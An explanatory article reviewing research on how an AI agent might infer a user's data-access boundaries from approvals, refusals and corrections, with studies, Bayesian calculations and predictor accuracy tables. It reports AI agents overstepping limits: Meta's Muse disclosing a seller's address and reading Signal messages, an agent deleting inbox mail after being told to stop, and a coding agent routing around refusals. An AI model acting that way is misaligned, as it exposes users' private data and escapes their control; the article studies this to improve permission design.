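# Learning one user's data-access boundaries from approvals, refusals and corrections

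## What the agent has to learn

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person using a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent runs the model in a loop. The model chooses a step, the surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it marks the task as finished. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a memory and a set of tools.

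Tools are operations that other software makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox or reading a file. Memory holds what the agent has recorded about its user, and persistent memory lasts from one session to the next. Wu and colleagues use a flight booking to show how the parts work together. The agent takes the dates and cities from the request, finds the traveller's name and date of birth in memory, and asks only for the credit card. Agents perform better the more they know about a person, but this need for personal data also raises privacy concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press account of Meta's agent Muse and OpenAI's "dots".

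People who give an agent a task seldom say which data it may use. "File my expenses" states a goal but doesn't list the folders, emails and accounts the agent may open. An agent that works repeatedly for the same person could infer what is allowed from that person's reactions. It would then be learning the boundary between data this user would and would not let it access for a given task and context.

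Suppose a user, Ana, has an agent that can access her email, calendar and cloud drive. Every month it files her work expenses. The first time, it asks to read a folder of receipts on the drive, and Ana says yes. Some weeks later she finds that it has also opened the bank statements in her email to match payments with receipts. She writes, "you did not need my bank statements for that". Another month it asks to look in a folder of medical papers for any bills that her employer refunds, and she says no.

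Ana has now given her agent an approval, a correction and a refusal. With an approval or a refusal, the user answers the agent's request for access. With a correction, the user tells the agent, after it has acted, that it read too much, too little or the wrong thing. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports a real correction from September 2026. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings, and it gave a buyer his home address and agreed to a pickup while he was out. He wrote back, "Don’t agree for pickup unless you check with me."

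### Technical access and implied scope

Ana's agent could open her bank statements because she had connected the mailbox that contained them, and its search tool opens every message. Technical access covers whatever the agent can open. Implied scope is narrower and covers only the data Ana would accept the agent reading for this task, although her request does not list it. Connecting an account establishes technical access but gives the agent almost no information about implied scope.

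*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one such personal agent, illustrates the gap with a user's request to reply to one email. An installation with broad privileges may expose the rest of the mailbox, contact records, earlier conversations with the same sender, related calendar entries and even local files that could help with the draft. The metadata alone can show whom the user writes to, how often and at what hours.

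Meta and some of its own staff have argued over this gap. In *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, one employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messenger, and that she had never given it access to other apps. Meta answered that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Reuters' tests, described in IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, suggest how both sides could believe they were right. On Android, Muse took the messages from the phone's notifications. On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot permissions granted during its initial setup. It did not break Signal's encryption, and iPhones blocked the same requests.

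The fact that a task needs certain data does not mean the user will let the agent use it, either. Wu and colleagues point out that some travellers would rather type in their departure city than have the agent infer it from the phone's location, and that users may withhold data a task requires because sharing it makes them uncomfortable. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, offers a workable rule for part of the problem. If the user wants a hotel's address in a calendar entry, the agent may look it up in the booking confirmation, since that fills in a detail the request left out. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to a stranger, the agent has no authority to obey it, because the user never asked for that. The rule does not cover how many other emails the agent may open while looking for the confirmation.

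People also disagree about the same access. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the day's tasks, including reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget, which is close to what Ana's agent did. Of the 34 participants who had to rule on every action, 12 allowed the agent to read the transactions. No real bank account was involved, so the split is weak evidence of what people would do at home, but it does show that a single rule about bank data would have suited only some of the participants. Yan also distinguishes what a task requires from what the user wants. For example, a trip can require the agent to pay for an airport ride, but the traveller may still want it to ask first.

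### Four answers, and when to ask for them

Agents usually put the question in a permission prompt. Wu and colleagues, who recruited 205 people to make permission decisions for an imagined assistant, offered them four answers. Participants could let the assistant have the data every time ("always") or only on this occasion ("yes, but ask me next time"). They could also refuse it for the moment ("no, but ask me next time") or for good ("never").

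OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, already had these options apart from "never". Each answer settles whether the agent may have the data now and whether the decision holds for later requests. "Always" creates a standing permission, a remembered approval that lets the agent access the data later without asking again. "Yes, but ask me next time" is a one-time permission that covers only the present access. If Ana picked "always" for the receipts folder, her agent could open it next month without asking, but after a one-time yes it would have to ask again.

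Across the study's eight domains, from entertainment to finance, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers settled only the case at hand. Even an "always" can overstate what the user meant to allow. Robb had given Muse "always allow" permissions when he connected his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he told the Associated Press he had assumed the agent would still check with him before sharing it.

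Designers of older systems could ask for permission once, when the user installed an app, or each time the app tried to access something sensitive. Asking at installation works if the developer knows in advance what the app will need, but nobody knows this for an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over the task, and the agent may discover that it needs a resource only after looking at intermediate results. Different ways of reaching the same goal also use different data. Ana's agent may have no reason to search her mail until it finds a hotel stay in the calendar with no matching receipt in the folder.

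Most people wouldn't write the list either. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, call it unrealistic to expect a user to set permissions for every file on a device. Yan made the job much easier by using only four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) and offering a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The 35 people who wrote rules this way chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 decisions. For private information, 23 chose "ask", ten "never" and two "allow". Their rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the total time saved was too uncertain to rely on.

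Asking at every access has the opposite fault. It suits a phone app that occasionally needs the user's location, but an agent may need several pieces of data for one request, and users overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). The paper reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to prompt the user frequently or to have a second language model review their actions, with little the user could see or change. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give it in advance. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

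### The learning loop

Learning from earlier answers is an attempt to avoid this choice. Ana responds to something the agent has asked or done, and the agent uses her response to estimate how likely she is to accept similar accesses. It then generalises by deciding whether "similar" covers only this folder, any folder of receipts, or anything that helps with expenses. It stores the result in persistent memory, where later rewriting can corrupt it. At the next expense claim, the agent either reuses the stored permission or treats it as expired because the job, the circumstances or Ana's wishes have changed. It then reads the data, asks Ana or leaves the data alone, and her response starts the process again.

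Researchers differ on how much the user should still see of permission decisions. Wu and colleagues propose a permission assistant that uses a person's past decisions to make later ones on their behalf. Cui and colleagues would show the user a batch of actions that their model predicts the user will approve, and let the user approve them all at once. This keeps the user's explicit approval but adds one more thing to read and click through.

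The agent can make two kinds of mistake. A false grant is access it treats as allowed although Ana would refuse it or already has. A needless block is access it withholds although she would allow it. A needless block leaves a receipt out of the claim or sends Ana a question she did not want. After a false grant, the agent has seen the data, and there is "no taking back" that, as the computer scientist Ebrahim Bagheri told the Associated Press, even if the user later withdraws access. An agent that never opened anything would make no false grants, but it would also file no expenses, so a count of either error means little alone. Yan therefore reports both the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked and the share of required actions that went through.

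Both errors are hard to count because they depend on what Ana would have said. She found out about the bank statements by chance. If she hadn't looked, the agent would have had no sign that anything was wrong and could have taken her silence for consent. Studies often avoid this problem by measuring against what the task requires. Wu and colleagues use "over-permissioning" for a participant sharing data the task did not require, and "under-permissioning" for a participant withholding data it did require. By that measure, someone who withholds a passport number from a booking that requires it has under-permissioned, even though they have made no mistake by their own boundary and an agent that read the number anyway would be making a false grant.

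### Estimates and enforced rules

The loop produces a prediction of Ana's answer, with a probability attached. Wu and colleagues work on predicting preferences, leave enforcing them to other systems, and warn that their assistant's decisions are probabilistic and sometimes wrong.

An enforced rule is a check that software outside the model applies to each access, whatever the model has concluded. In an example from *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a user asks the agent to find free days in June 2026. The agent tries to read the calendar and the system stops the call. The user grants read access to that month on a dashboard, and the agent repeats the same call and succeeds. Michael and Roesner nonetheless do not count AC4A among the systems with fully predictable enforcement, because it relies on functions that outside tool makers supply, and those functions might call a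 language model.

Telling the model about a boundary does not enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to "confirm before acting"; it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A note in memory to stay out of the medical folder has the same weakness if it relies only on the model's compliance.

Enforcement can fail too, at the point where somebody or something translates the user's wish into terms that software can check. Yan built a component in which a language model sorts tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation with a "never" rule on each category of action, it let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Zhou and Zhang give a case where the checking works perfectly and the result is still wrong. A user permits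 the agent to send one summary to Alice, the system issues a credential that simply allows sending mail, and the mail service, which correctly accepts the credential, will deliver anything to anyone. They write the condition for avoiding this as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the policy the user approved, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, E(M(P)) the effects those controls allow, and α a translation of the effects into the policy's own terms. Everything the controls let through must lie inside what the user approved, ⟦P⟧. If Ana's yes to the receipts folder ends up as permission to read the whole drive, the condition fails, and the software will wave the agent into the medical folder as well.

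Her refusal of that folder is easy to enforce, since software can block the folder by name. But a rule based on folder names can't determine whether she would also refuse the agent access to a physiotherapist's invoice in her mail, so the agent can only estimate this.

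## How much an approval, a refusal or a correction reveals

When Ana approves her agent's request to read the receipts folder, she probably wants it to read the receipts. But she may have approved it because she was in a hurry, because she assumed the agent knew what it needed, or because she had already approved nine requests that morning. The agent receives the same answer in every case, so how much it can learn from her approval depends on how often people approve access they don't want.

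### Saying yes to unnecessary data

The closest evidence on personal data comes from the user study by Wu and colleagues. Of the 205 recruits, 203 gave valid responses, each answering 20 permission questions for an imagined assistant, such as whether a tax tool could have their social security number. In five of the questions, the researchers deliberately included data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. Participants had also just answered questions about their attitude to privacy, which tends to make people more careful.

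Most participants shared too much anyway. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, while 8.9% never withheld data the task needed, so over-sharing was the more common fault. How often it happened is unclear. The paper reports that 90% of participants over-shared on at least 15.4% of requests, and that 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of data types. These figures can't both be true of the same set of requests, so the over-sharing rate may count only requests for unnecessary data.

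Refusals seem to have depended on how sensitive the data was at least as much as on whether the task needed it. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport details 54.0% of the time when the task needed them. They shared a "workspace name", a label used by office chat software, in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, perhaps because few of them knew what it was.

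Participants had also marked which data they thought the assistant would need, so Wu and colleagues could separate honest misjudgement from carelessness. When people correctly thought data was necessary, they shared it 88.9% of the time. When the assistant wrongly presented data as necessary and they believed it, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even people who had correctly judged the data unnecessary shared it 37.6% of the time. An agent that convinces users it needs unnecessary data will therefore get approval almost as often as one that asks for data it does need.

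The wording of an answer helps a little in telling whether the task needed the data. Among people who thought the data necessary, "yes, but ask me next time" made up 47.1% of the answers about data the task needed and 48.2% of the answers about planted data, so a one-time yes gave almost no information about need. "Always" was somewhat more informative, at 41.8% for needed data and 30.2% for planted data. "No, but ask me next time" rose from 4.9% for needed data to 12.0% for planted data, while "never" rose only from 6.1% to 9.5%, possibly because some people won't share a passport number for any task.

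Answers also varied with the subject. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data and "never" for 2.9%, compared with 22.2% and 16.9% for financial data. Within travel, they chose "always" for 43.9% of calendar requests but 17.8% of requests involving a cloud drive, where the travel documents were passport scans and visa records. If Ana lets her agent read her calendar to plan a trip, the agent learns very little about whether she would let it read her cloud drive.

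Individual participants were fairly consistent. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so in smart-home tasks. In shopping, finance and travel, between 32.1% and 44.4% did. Wu and colleagues take this consistency as a reason to predict people's later decisions from earlier ones. But a person who approves every request without reading it is also consistent, and the study took about 18 minutes, so it can't show whether anyone would answer the same way a month later. The ten participants whose answers varied most all rated privacy as very important. Within finance, people like them often refused to share a social security number but shared a savings goal. Their answers are harder to predict, but each one probably reveals more, because a person who sometimes refuses is choosing what to share.

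### Habit

Developers who use coding agents face permission prompts all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval before starting work.

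Most commands are routine, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the response. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when the tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

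This data comes from Anthropic, which published it to support making "auto mode" the default in its product, and it concerns commands, not access to personal data. In auto mode, a second model, in place of the user, checks the agent's actions. In the same test, this automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

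Independent researchers found the same habit through interviews and a survey. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as sufficient evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision later. The percentages are rough because participants volunteered and described their own behaviour.

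They found that almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions, and that 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Opening Ana's bank statements requires only read access. If she behaves like these developers, she will give the least thought to the requests that define her boundary on data, which makes that boundary harder for an agent to learn.

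According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a consultation by the US standards agency NIST.

Even an attentive user can't judge a request properly when the prompt leaves out the relevant fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which approval prompts had shown the command instead of its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information from outside the action itself. If Ana approves her agent's request to "search mail for receipts", the agent can't infer anything about access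 to her bank statements, because she had no reason to think of them.

### How far one answer moves the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on this. Call an access "wanted" if Ana would accept it after considering it properly, and "unwanted" if she would not. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that the access is wanted divided by the probability that it is unwanted:

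odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | wanted) / P(answer | unwanted)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often people give this answer to wanted requests with how often they give it to unwanted ones. A ratio of 1 means the answer carries no information.

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approve unwanted requests at that rate and wanted ones 99% of the time, an approval multiplies the odds that a request was wanted by 0.99 / 0.864, or about 1.15. A refusal divides those odds by 0.136 / 0.01, or 13.6. This calculation is only an illustration, since the 99% is an assumption and nobody has measured these rates for one person's private data.

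If Ana's agent starts out 80% sure that she would accept a data access, one approval raises its confidence to 82%, while one refusal lowers it from 80% to 23%. It would take about 19 approvals to cancel a single refusal, assuming each approval is separate evidence. If Ana has stopped reading the prompts, her approvals all have the same cause, and the agent learns almost nothing from those after the first.

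The approval result barely depends on the assumption that people approve 99% of wanted requests. Even if they approved all of them, the ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.864, or 1.16. The refusal result depends heavily on the assumption because it comes from dividing by the small share of wanted requests that people refuse. Anthropic's 97% approval rate across all prompts gives a rough check. If people approve 86.4% of unwanted prompts, they must approve at least 97% of wanted ones to reach that rate. At exactly 97%, a refusal shifts the odds by a factor of only about 4.5. The 99% assumption would mean that roughly one prompt in six is unwanted, which seems too many. The true factor may therefore be closer to 4.5 than to 13.6, provided that people behave in everyday use as they did in the test.

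Fatigue changes the factors within a single session. If the 99% stays fixed, an approval has a factor of 0.99 / 0.83, or 1.19, early in the day and 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04, after 50 prompts.

Other studies allow the same calculation. Yan asked one group of participants to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the day's tasks required and 40.3% of the actions that went beyond those tasks.

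| Source | Kind of request | Approval rate when it fits the task | Approval rate when it does not | Shift from an approval | Shift from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | commands | 99% (assumed) | 86.4% | 1.15 | 13.6 |
| Yan | everyday actions | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | data the participant thought necessary | 88.9% | 78.2% | 1.14 | 2.0 |

In all three rows, a refusal changes the estimate more than an approval does, but how much more varies widely. The last row is closest to the choice Ana faces, and in that row a refusal only doubles the odds that the request was out of place.

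The table still classifies requests by the task rather than by the user's own boundary, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants in that group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for one. Most of them were presumably glad of the call, so counting their answers as mistakes makes approvals look less informative than they are.

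Yan also compares approvals with participants' own stated wishes in a few cases. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should do certain kinds of thing automatically, ask first or never do them. In the group that set its own rules, participants later received 56 prompts for kinds of overreaching action to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Yan's data can't show whether they had changed their minds on seeing the particular case or had just clicked through. An agent that remembered only the approvals would have lost the earlier "never", which may have been the more considered answer.

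### Interpreting a refusal

A refusal is strong evidence that something was wrong with the request, but it often doesn't show what. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether that route was consistent with his refusals. The researchers distinguish denying one action, such as reading a file of passwords, from ruling out every approach that depends on having the password, but most prompts have the same button for both.

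Ana's refusal to share the medical folder is also ambiguous. She may object to the agent seeing anything about her health, or to it opening the whole folder when two of the papers would have been enough. Or she may have decided not to claim medical bills this month, in which case her refusal has nothing to do with privacy.

The agent's own conduct can also cause refusals. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 68.0% of participants used "never" at least once when the assistant asked only for necessary data, compared with 78.8% on questions with planted data. The share who used "always" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. The researchers suggest that some users became more cautious after seeing the assistant make mistakes. If so, a refusal that follows a mistake partly reflects the user's view of the agent, and the agent would be wrong to treat it as evidence only about the data.

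The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people give more thought to a description of the whole job than to a string of separate prompts. But a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy, without objecting to any of the access it involves, so a rejected plan may be less useful than a rejected prompt for locating a data-access boundary.

### Corrections and silence

Corrections are voluntary, so when Ana tells her agent that it didn't need her bank statements for the expenses, she has noticed the access, minded it and taken the trouble to say so. People rarely do that by reflex, so fatigue should produce few false corrections. Her message also includes a reason, which a click on "no" would not. She objected that the statements were unnecessary for the expenses, which would leave the agent free to ask for them if she wanted help with a mortgage application.

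An agent that relied only on corrections would have to cross Ana's boundary to find it. It also can't treat every complaint as a request for less access, since some users complain that it read too little.

Corrections become relatively more important as people stop answering prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of real use, reports that new users automatically approve about 20% of Claude Code sessions and that more experienced users grant more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, on the same study, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users give fewer approvals and refusals, which leaves occasional objections separated by long silences.

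Silence may mean that Ana accepts what the agent did, or that she never noticed. Researchers who trained software with human feedback faced the same ambiguity. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which trainers were told either that silence would count as praise or that it would count as criticism. The learning program performed well only when it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told it would. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a sensible training strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising good behaviour once the learner has adopted it, so silence can follow good behaviour. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes instructing a language model to count it as positive feedback when a user "simply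 move[s] on to the next stage".

That reading makes sense if the user has seen the result, as people usually have in a conversation, but data access leaves little to see. Only 26.2% of the respondents surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, who were software professionals, said they watched which files their agent read. Suppose that only such people can notice an unwanted read, that half of them object when they do, and that nobody objects to a wanted one. Treating the share of people as a share of reads, 13.1% of unwanted reads would then bring a correction and 86.9% would bring silence. Silence would multiply the odds that the read was wanted by 1 / 0.869, or 1.15, the same factor as an approval in the Claude Code example. This average hides a large difference between users. The factor is exactly 1 for someone who never looks, however many months pass without a complaint, while silence is close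 to proof of consent from someone who checks every access and objects to every unwanted one.

A user who looks at the result may still approve a disclosure they would consider harmful. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) had 300 people draft a message, such as a reply to their mother asking about work, and then compare it with an agent's version that revealed something sensitive, such as confidential plans. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then asked participants to rate how harmful each disclosure was, so that the choices could be judged by the participants' own standards. Nearly half (48.0%) had preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the agent's message, and to 55.0% when "both are good" was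 also counted. Only 28.3% of participants kept a draft that leaked less and mentioned privacy when explaining why. The study measured what people sent, not what an agent had read, but its participants had the sensitive sentence in front of them, while Ana would have had to look for hers.

The agent could learn more from Ana's silence if she had read a list of what it had opened. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of this kind. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or volume, so the agent could not assume that Ana had read a list it sent her.

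## Predicting a user's next decision from earlier ones

Researchers first tried to predict permission decisions on smartphones, where apps ask for things like location, contacts and text messages. *Follow My Recommendations: A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reports that an average user might have to settle 100 or more permissions. Its assistant asked each user some questions, assigned them to a profile of like-minded people and recommended that profile's settings. In a field test, 72 people used the assistant on their own Android phones and adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. The assistant then sent daily "privacy nudges" prompting them to review their settings, but they changed only 5.1% of the recommendations they had adopted.

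When a permission setting applies in all circumstances, someone who lets a map app see their location while they look for a restaurant also lets it see their location at night. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, considered this too coarse and tried to predict the user's answer to each request. They analysed data from 131 people whose phones ran a modified version of Android for at least 20 days. Apps on these phones requested sensitive data about every six seconds, far too often to ask the user about each request, so once a day the phone described a request that had just happened and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. The answer had no effect on what the app received. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests in the sample.

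Newer versions of Android asked users the first time an app requested a type of data and applied that answer to every later request. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that this rule would have matched a typical participant's wishes 84.6% of the time, but its accuracy differed between two groups. About 53% of participants, whom the researchers called Defaulters, refused almost everything or almost nothing, and the rule was right for them 93.3% of the time. The other 47%, the Contextuals, refused between 10% and 90% of requests, and their answers depended on circumstances such as whether the app was visible on the screen. The rule was right for them only 64.5% of the time. Ana, who allows the receipts folder and refuses the medical one, would be a Contextual.

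The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. Its inputs included the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible and how often the user had refused similar requests. When trained only on other people's answers, the program had a median accuracy of 66.6% for new users overall and 56.2% for Contextuals, little better than chance. After 12 answers from the new user, the overall median reached 96.8%.

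That last result probably doesn't carry over to agents. The researchers asked participants up to three times about the same combination of app, data type and visibility, and trained the program on the first answer for each of up to 12 combinations. Many of the answers it then had to predict must have been repeats, which are easier to predict than answers about data the program has never encountered. Even so, ten people, none of them Defaulters, were still hard to predict after 12 answers. The program had low confidence in its predictions for some of their decisions, and its median accuracy for these ten people was 60.2%.

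### How the agent predictor works

Wijesekera and colleagues covered ten types of permission, while Wu and colleagues' questions to participants covered 142 types of data, and a real agent will keep encountering new ones. A conventional classifier would need retraining for each new type, so Wu and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which can interpret a type of data from its name.

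They used in-context learning, which puts examples in the model's prompt without changing the model itself. The prompt gave the model the role of a permission assistant and described the user's age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. It then listed the user's earlier decisions, each with the original request, the type of data, the tool that wanted it and the user's answer. The model returned a prediction for the new case and a confidence score. Ana's list would include her yes to the receipts folder and her no to the medical papers, and the model might have to predict whether she would allow a search of her email for hotel bookings.

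The second part of the system, collaborative filtering, predicts a user's decisions from other people's. Wu and colleagues set up a table with a row for each user and a column for each data type in a given context, and marked each known answer "share" or "don't share". Most cells were empty, and the method had to predict them. Among pairs of participants who had answered the same questions, 69.7% made similar choices on at least 60% of the data types, which gave some reason to expect this to work.

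To fill in the table, they used LightGCN, a neural network that treats it as a graph. Each user and each request is a point, and a line connects the two where the user has given an answer. The network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each point by repeatedly averaging the numbers of its neighbours. The prediction for user u and request r comes from

score(u, r) = e_u · e_r

where e_u and e_r are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The system predicts "allow" if the score is above a cutoff. Wu and colleagues set the cutoff so that the system wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked at equal rates.

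The network can't make predictions about a type of data that is missing from its table, and the language model is given only one person's history, so Wu and colleagues combined them by adding the network's predictions to the language model's prompt as further examples. One such example gives the decision "deny" when a tax tool requests the user's social security number to retrieve last year's tax details. They included only predictions in a range of scores where the network's two error rates were both below 5%, which covered 35.0% of requests. Including all the network's predictions made the combined system less accurate.

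The test used only "always" and "never" answers and excluded participants who had given such answers to fewer than five questions. This left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. The questions were divided into five parts, and the answers in each part were predicted from those in the other four.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of refusals it wrongly allowed | Share of approvals it wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
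| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| In-context learning | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The combination was only 0.7 points more accurate than the language model alone, about as much as the results varied between parts of the data. Most of the system's information about a user seems to come from that user's own history.

### Checking the accuracy figures

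An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Of the 7,563 decisions, 5,244 were approvals and 2,319 were refusals, so always predicting "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time. The table compares this baseline with the combined predictor given different amounts of the user's history.

| Earlier questions in the prompt | Accuracy | Share of refusals wrongly allowed | Share of approvals wrongly blocked |
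|---|---|---|---|
| Always "allow", no model | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without a user's earlier decisions, the predictor was less accurate than the rule that allows everything. It blocked 69.4% of the accesses users would refuse, but it also withheld a third of the data they would have shared. An agent that knows only its user's age, education and general attitude to privacy has little basis for deciding on the user's behalf.

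One to four earlier questions raised prediction accuracy by 10.8 points, and the three further increases in history added 4.4, 1.6 and 1.4 points. A single question could cover several pieces of data, so even a short history could contain several decisions. The 181 participants each contributed almost 42 usable decisions on average from no more than 20 questions. With the full history, the predictor was wrong in 14.9% of cases, about half the error rate of always allowing access.

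The 15.2% in the last row is the false-positive rate, the share of accesses the user would refuse that the predictor allows. That is roughly 350 of the 2,319 refusals in the data. Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8%, meaning that 7.2% of the accesses the predictor allowed were unwanted. Precision depends on how often people say yes. If the predictor made errors at the same rates for the phone users studied by Wijesekera and colleagues, who would have refused 60% of requests, about 21% of the accesses it allowed would be unwanted. A high precision figure from other people should therefore be less reassuring for a more protective user.

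Two choices in the study probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Counting only "always" and "never" removed the one-time answers, which made up more than half of all responses. People may give those answers when they are unsure, so the 85.1% applies to their firmest decisions. The test also ignored time. Everyone answered in one sitting, and because the questions were divided into five parts, the predictor often used later answers to predict earlier ones. Wijesekera and colleagues tested one version of their program by adding answers in the order people gave them and predicting the last fifth. Its accuracy was 93.8%, somewhat lower than their best result, but the test covered only six weeks.

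It is also unclear whether the predictor was tested on requests for unnecessary data. Wu and colleagues left the unnecessary data they had planted out of most of their analysis. If they also left it out of the predictor's test, the task justified every request in that test, and the false-positive rate can't be used to judge how the predictor would handle an agent that asks for bank statements it doesn't need.

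The system can make fewer mistakes if it acts only on confident predictions and leaves the rest to the user. When the combined predictor acted only on predictions with a confidence score of at least 0.91, it was right 94.4% of the time, but its coverage fell to 25.9%, so Ana would still have to answer about three requests in four. Collaborative filtering on its own did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage, but it works only for data types already in its table. Wu and colleagues appear to have picked these thresholds after seeing the results, so the same thresholds might do less well with new users. The figures also don't show how many of the confident predictions concerned data that almost everyone shares, such as music listening history, for which an agent has little need for personalised predictions. A designer choosing a threshold would also need to consider how harmful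 each kind of mistake is.

### People who draw sharp lines

The predictor's average accuracy of 85.1% hides wide variation between users. It was right every time for 12.7% of users and made no false grants for 37.2%. But for the 36 users it predicted worst, its average accuracy was 69.7% and its precision 69.2%, so they had refused almost a third of the accesses it allowed.

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in trust in AI or concern for privacy between the poorly predicted users and the best-predicted ones. The poorly predicted users had less history, with an average of 9.4 earlier questions against 11.7, which may explain part of the gap in prediction accuracy. Their willingness to share also tended to vary more between domains.

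In the most extreme example, the predictor was right only 49.0% of the time. The user usually shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks, but usually refused for social, finance and shopping tasks. Wu and colleagues measure this variation by the standard deviation of a person's approval rate across domains, which was 0.43 for this user. Someone who allowed everything in half the domains and nothing in the other half would have a value of 0.5. The predictor was right 98.0% of the time for a user whose value was 0.01.

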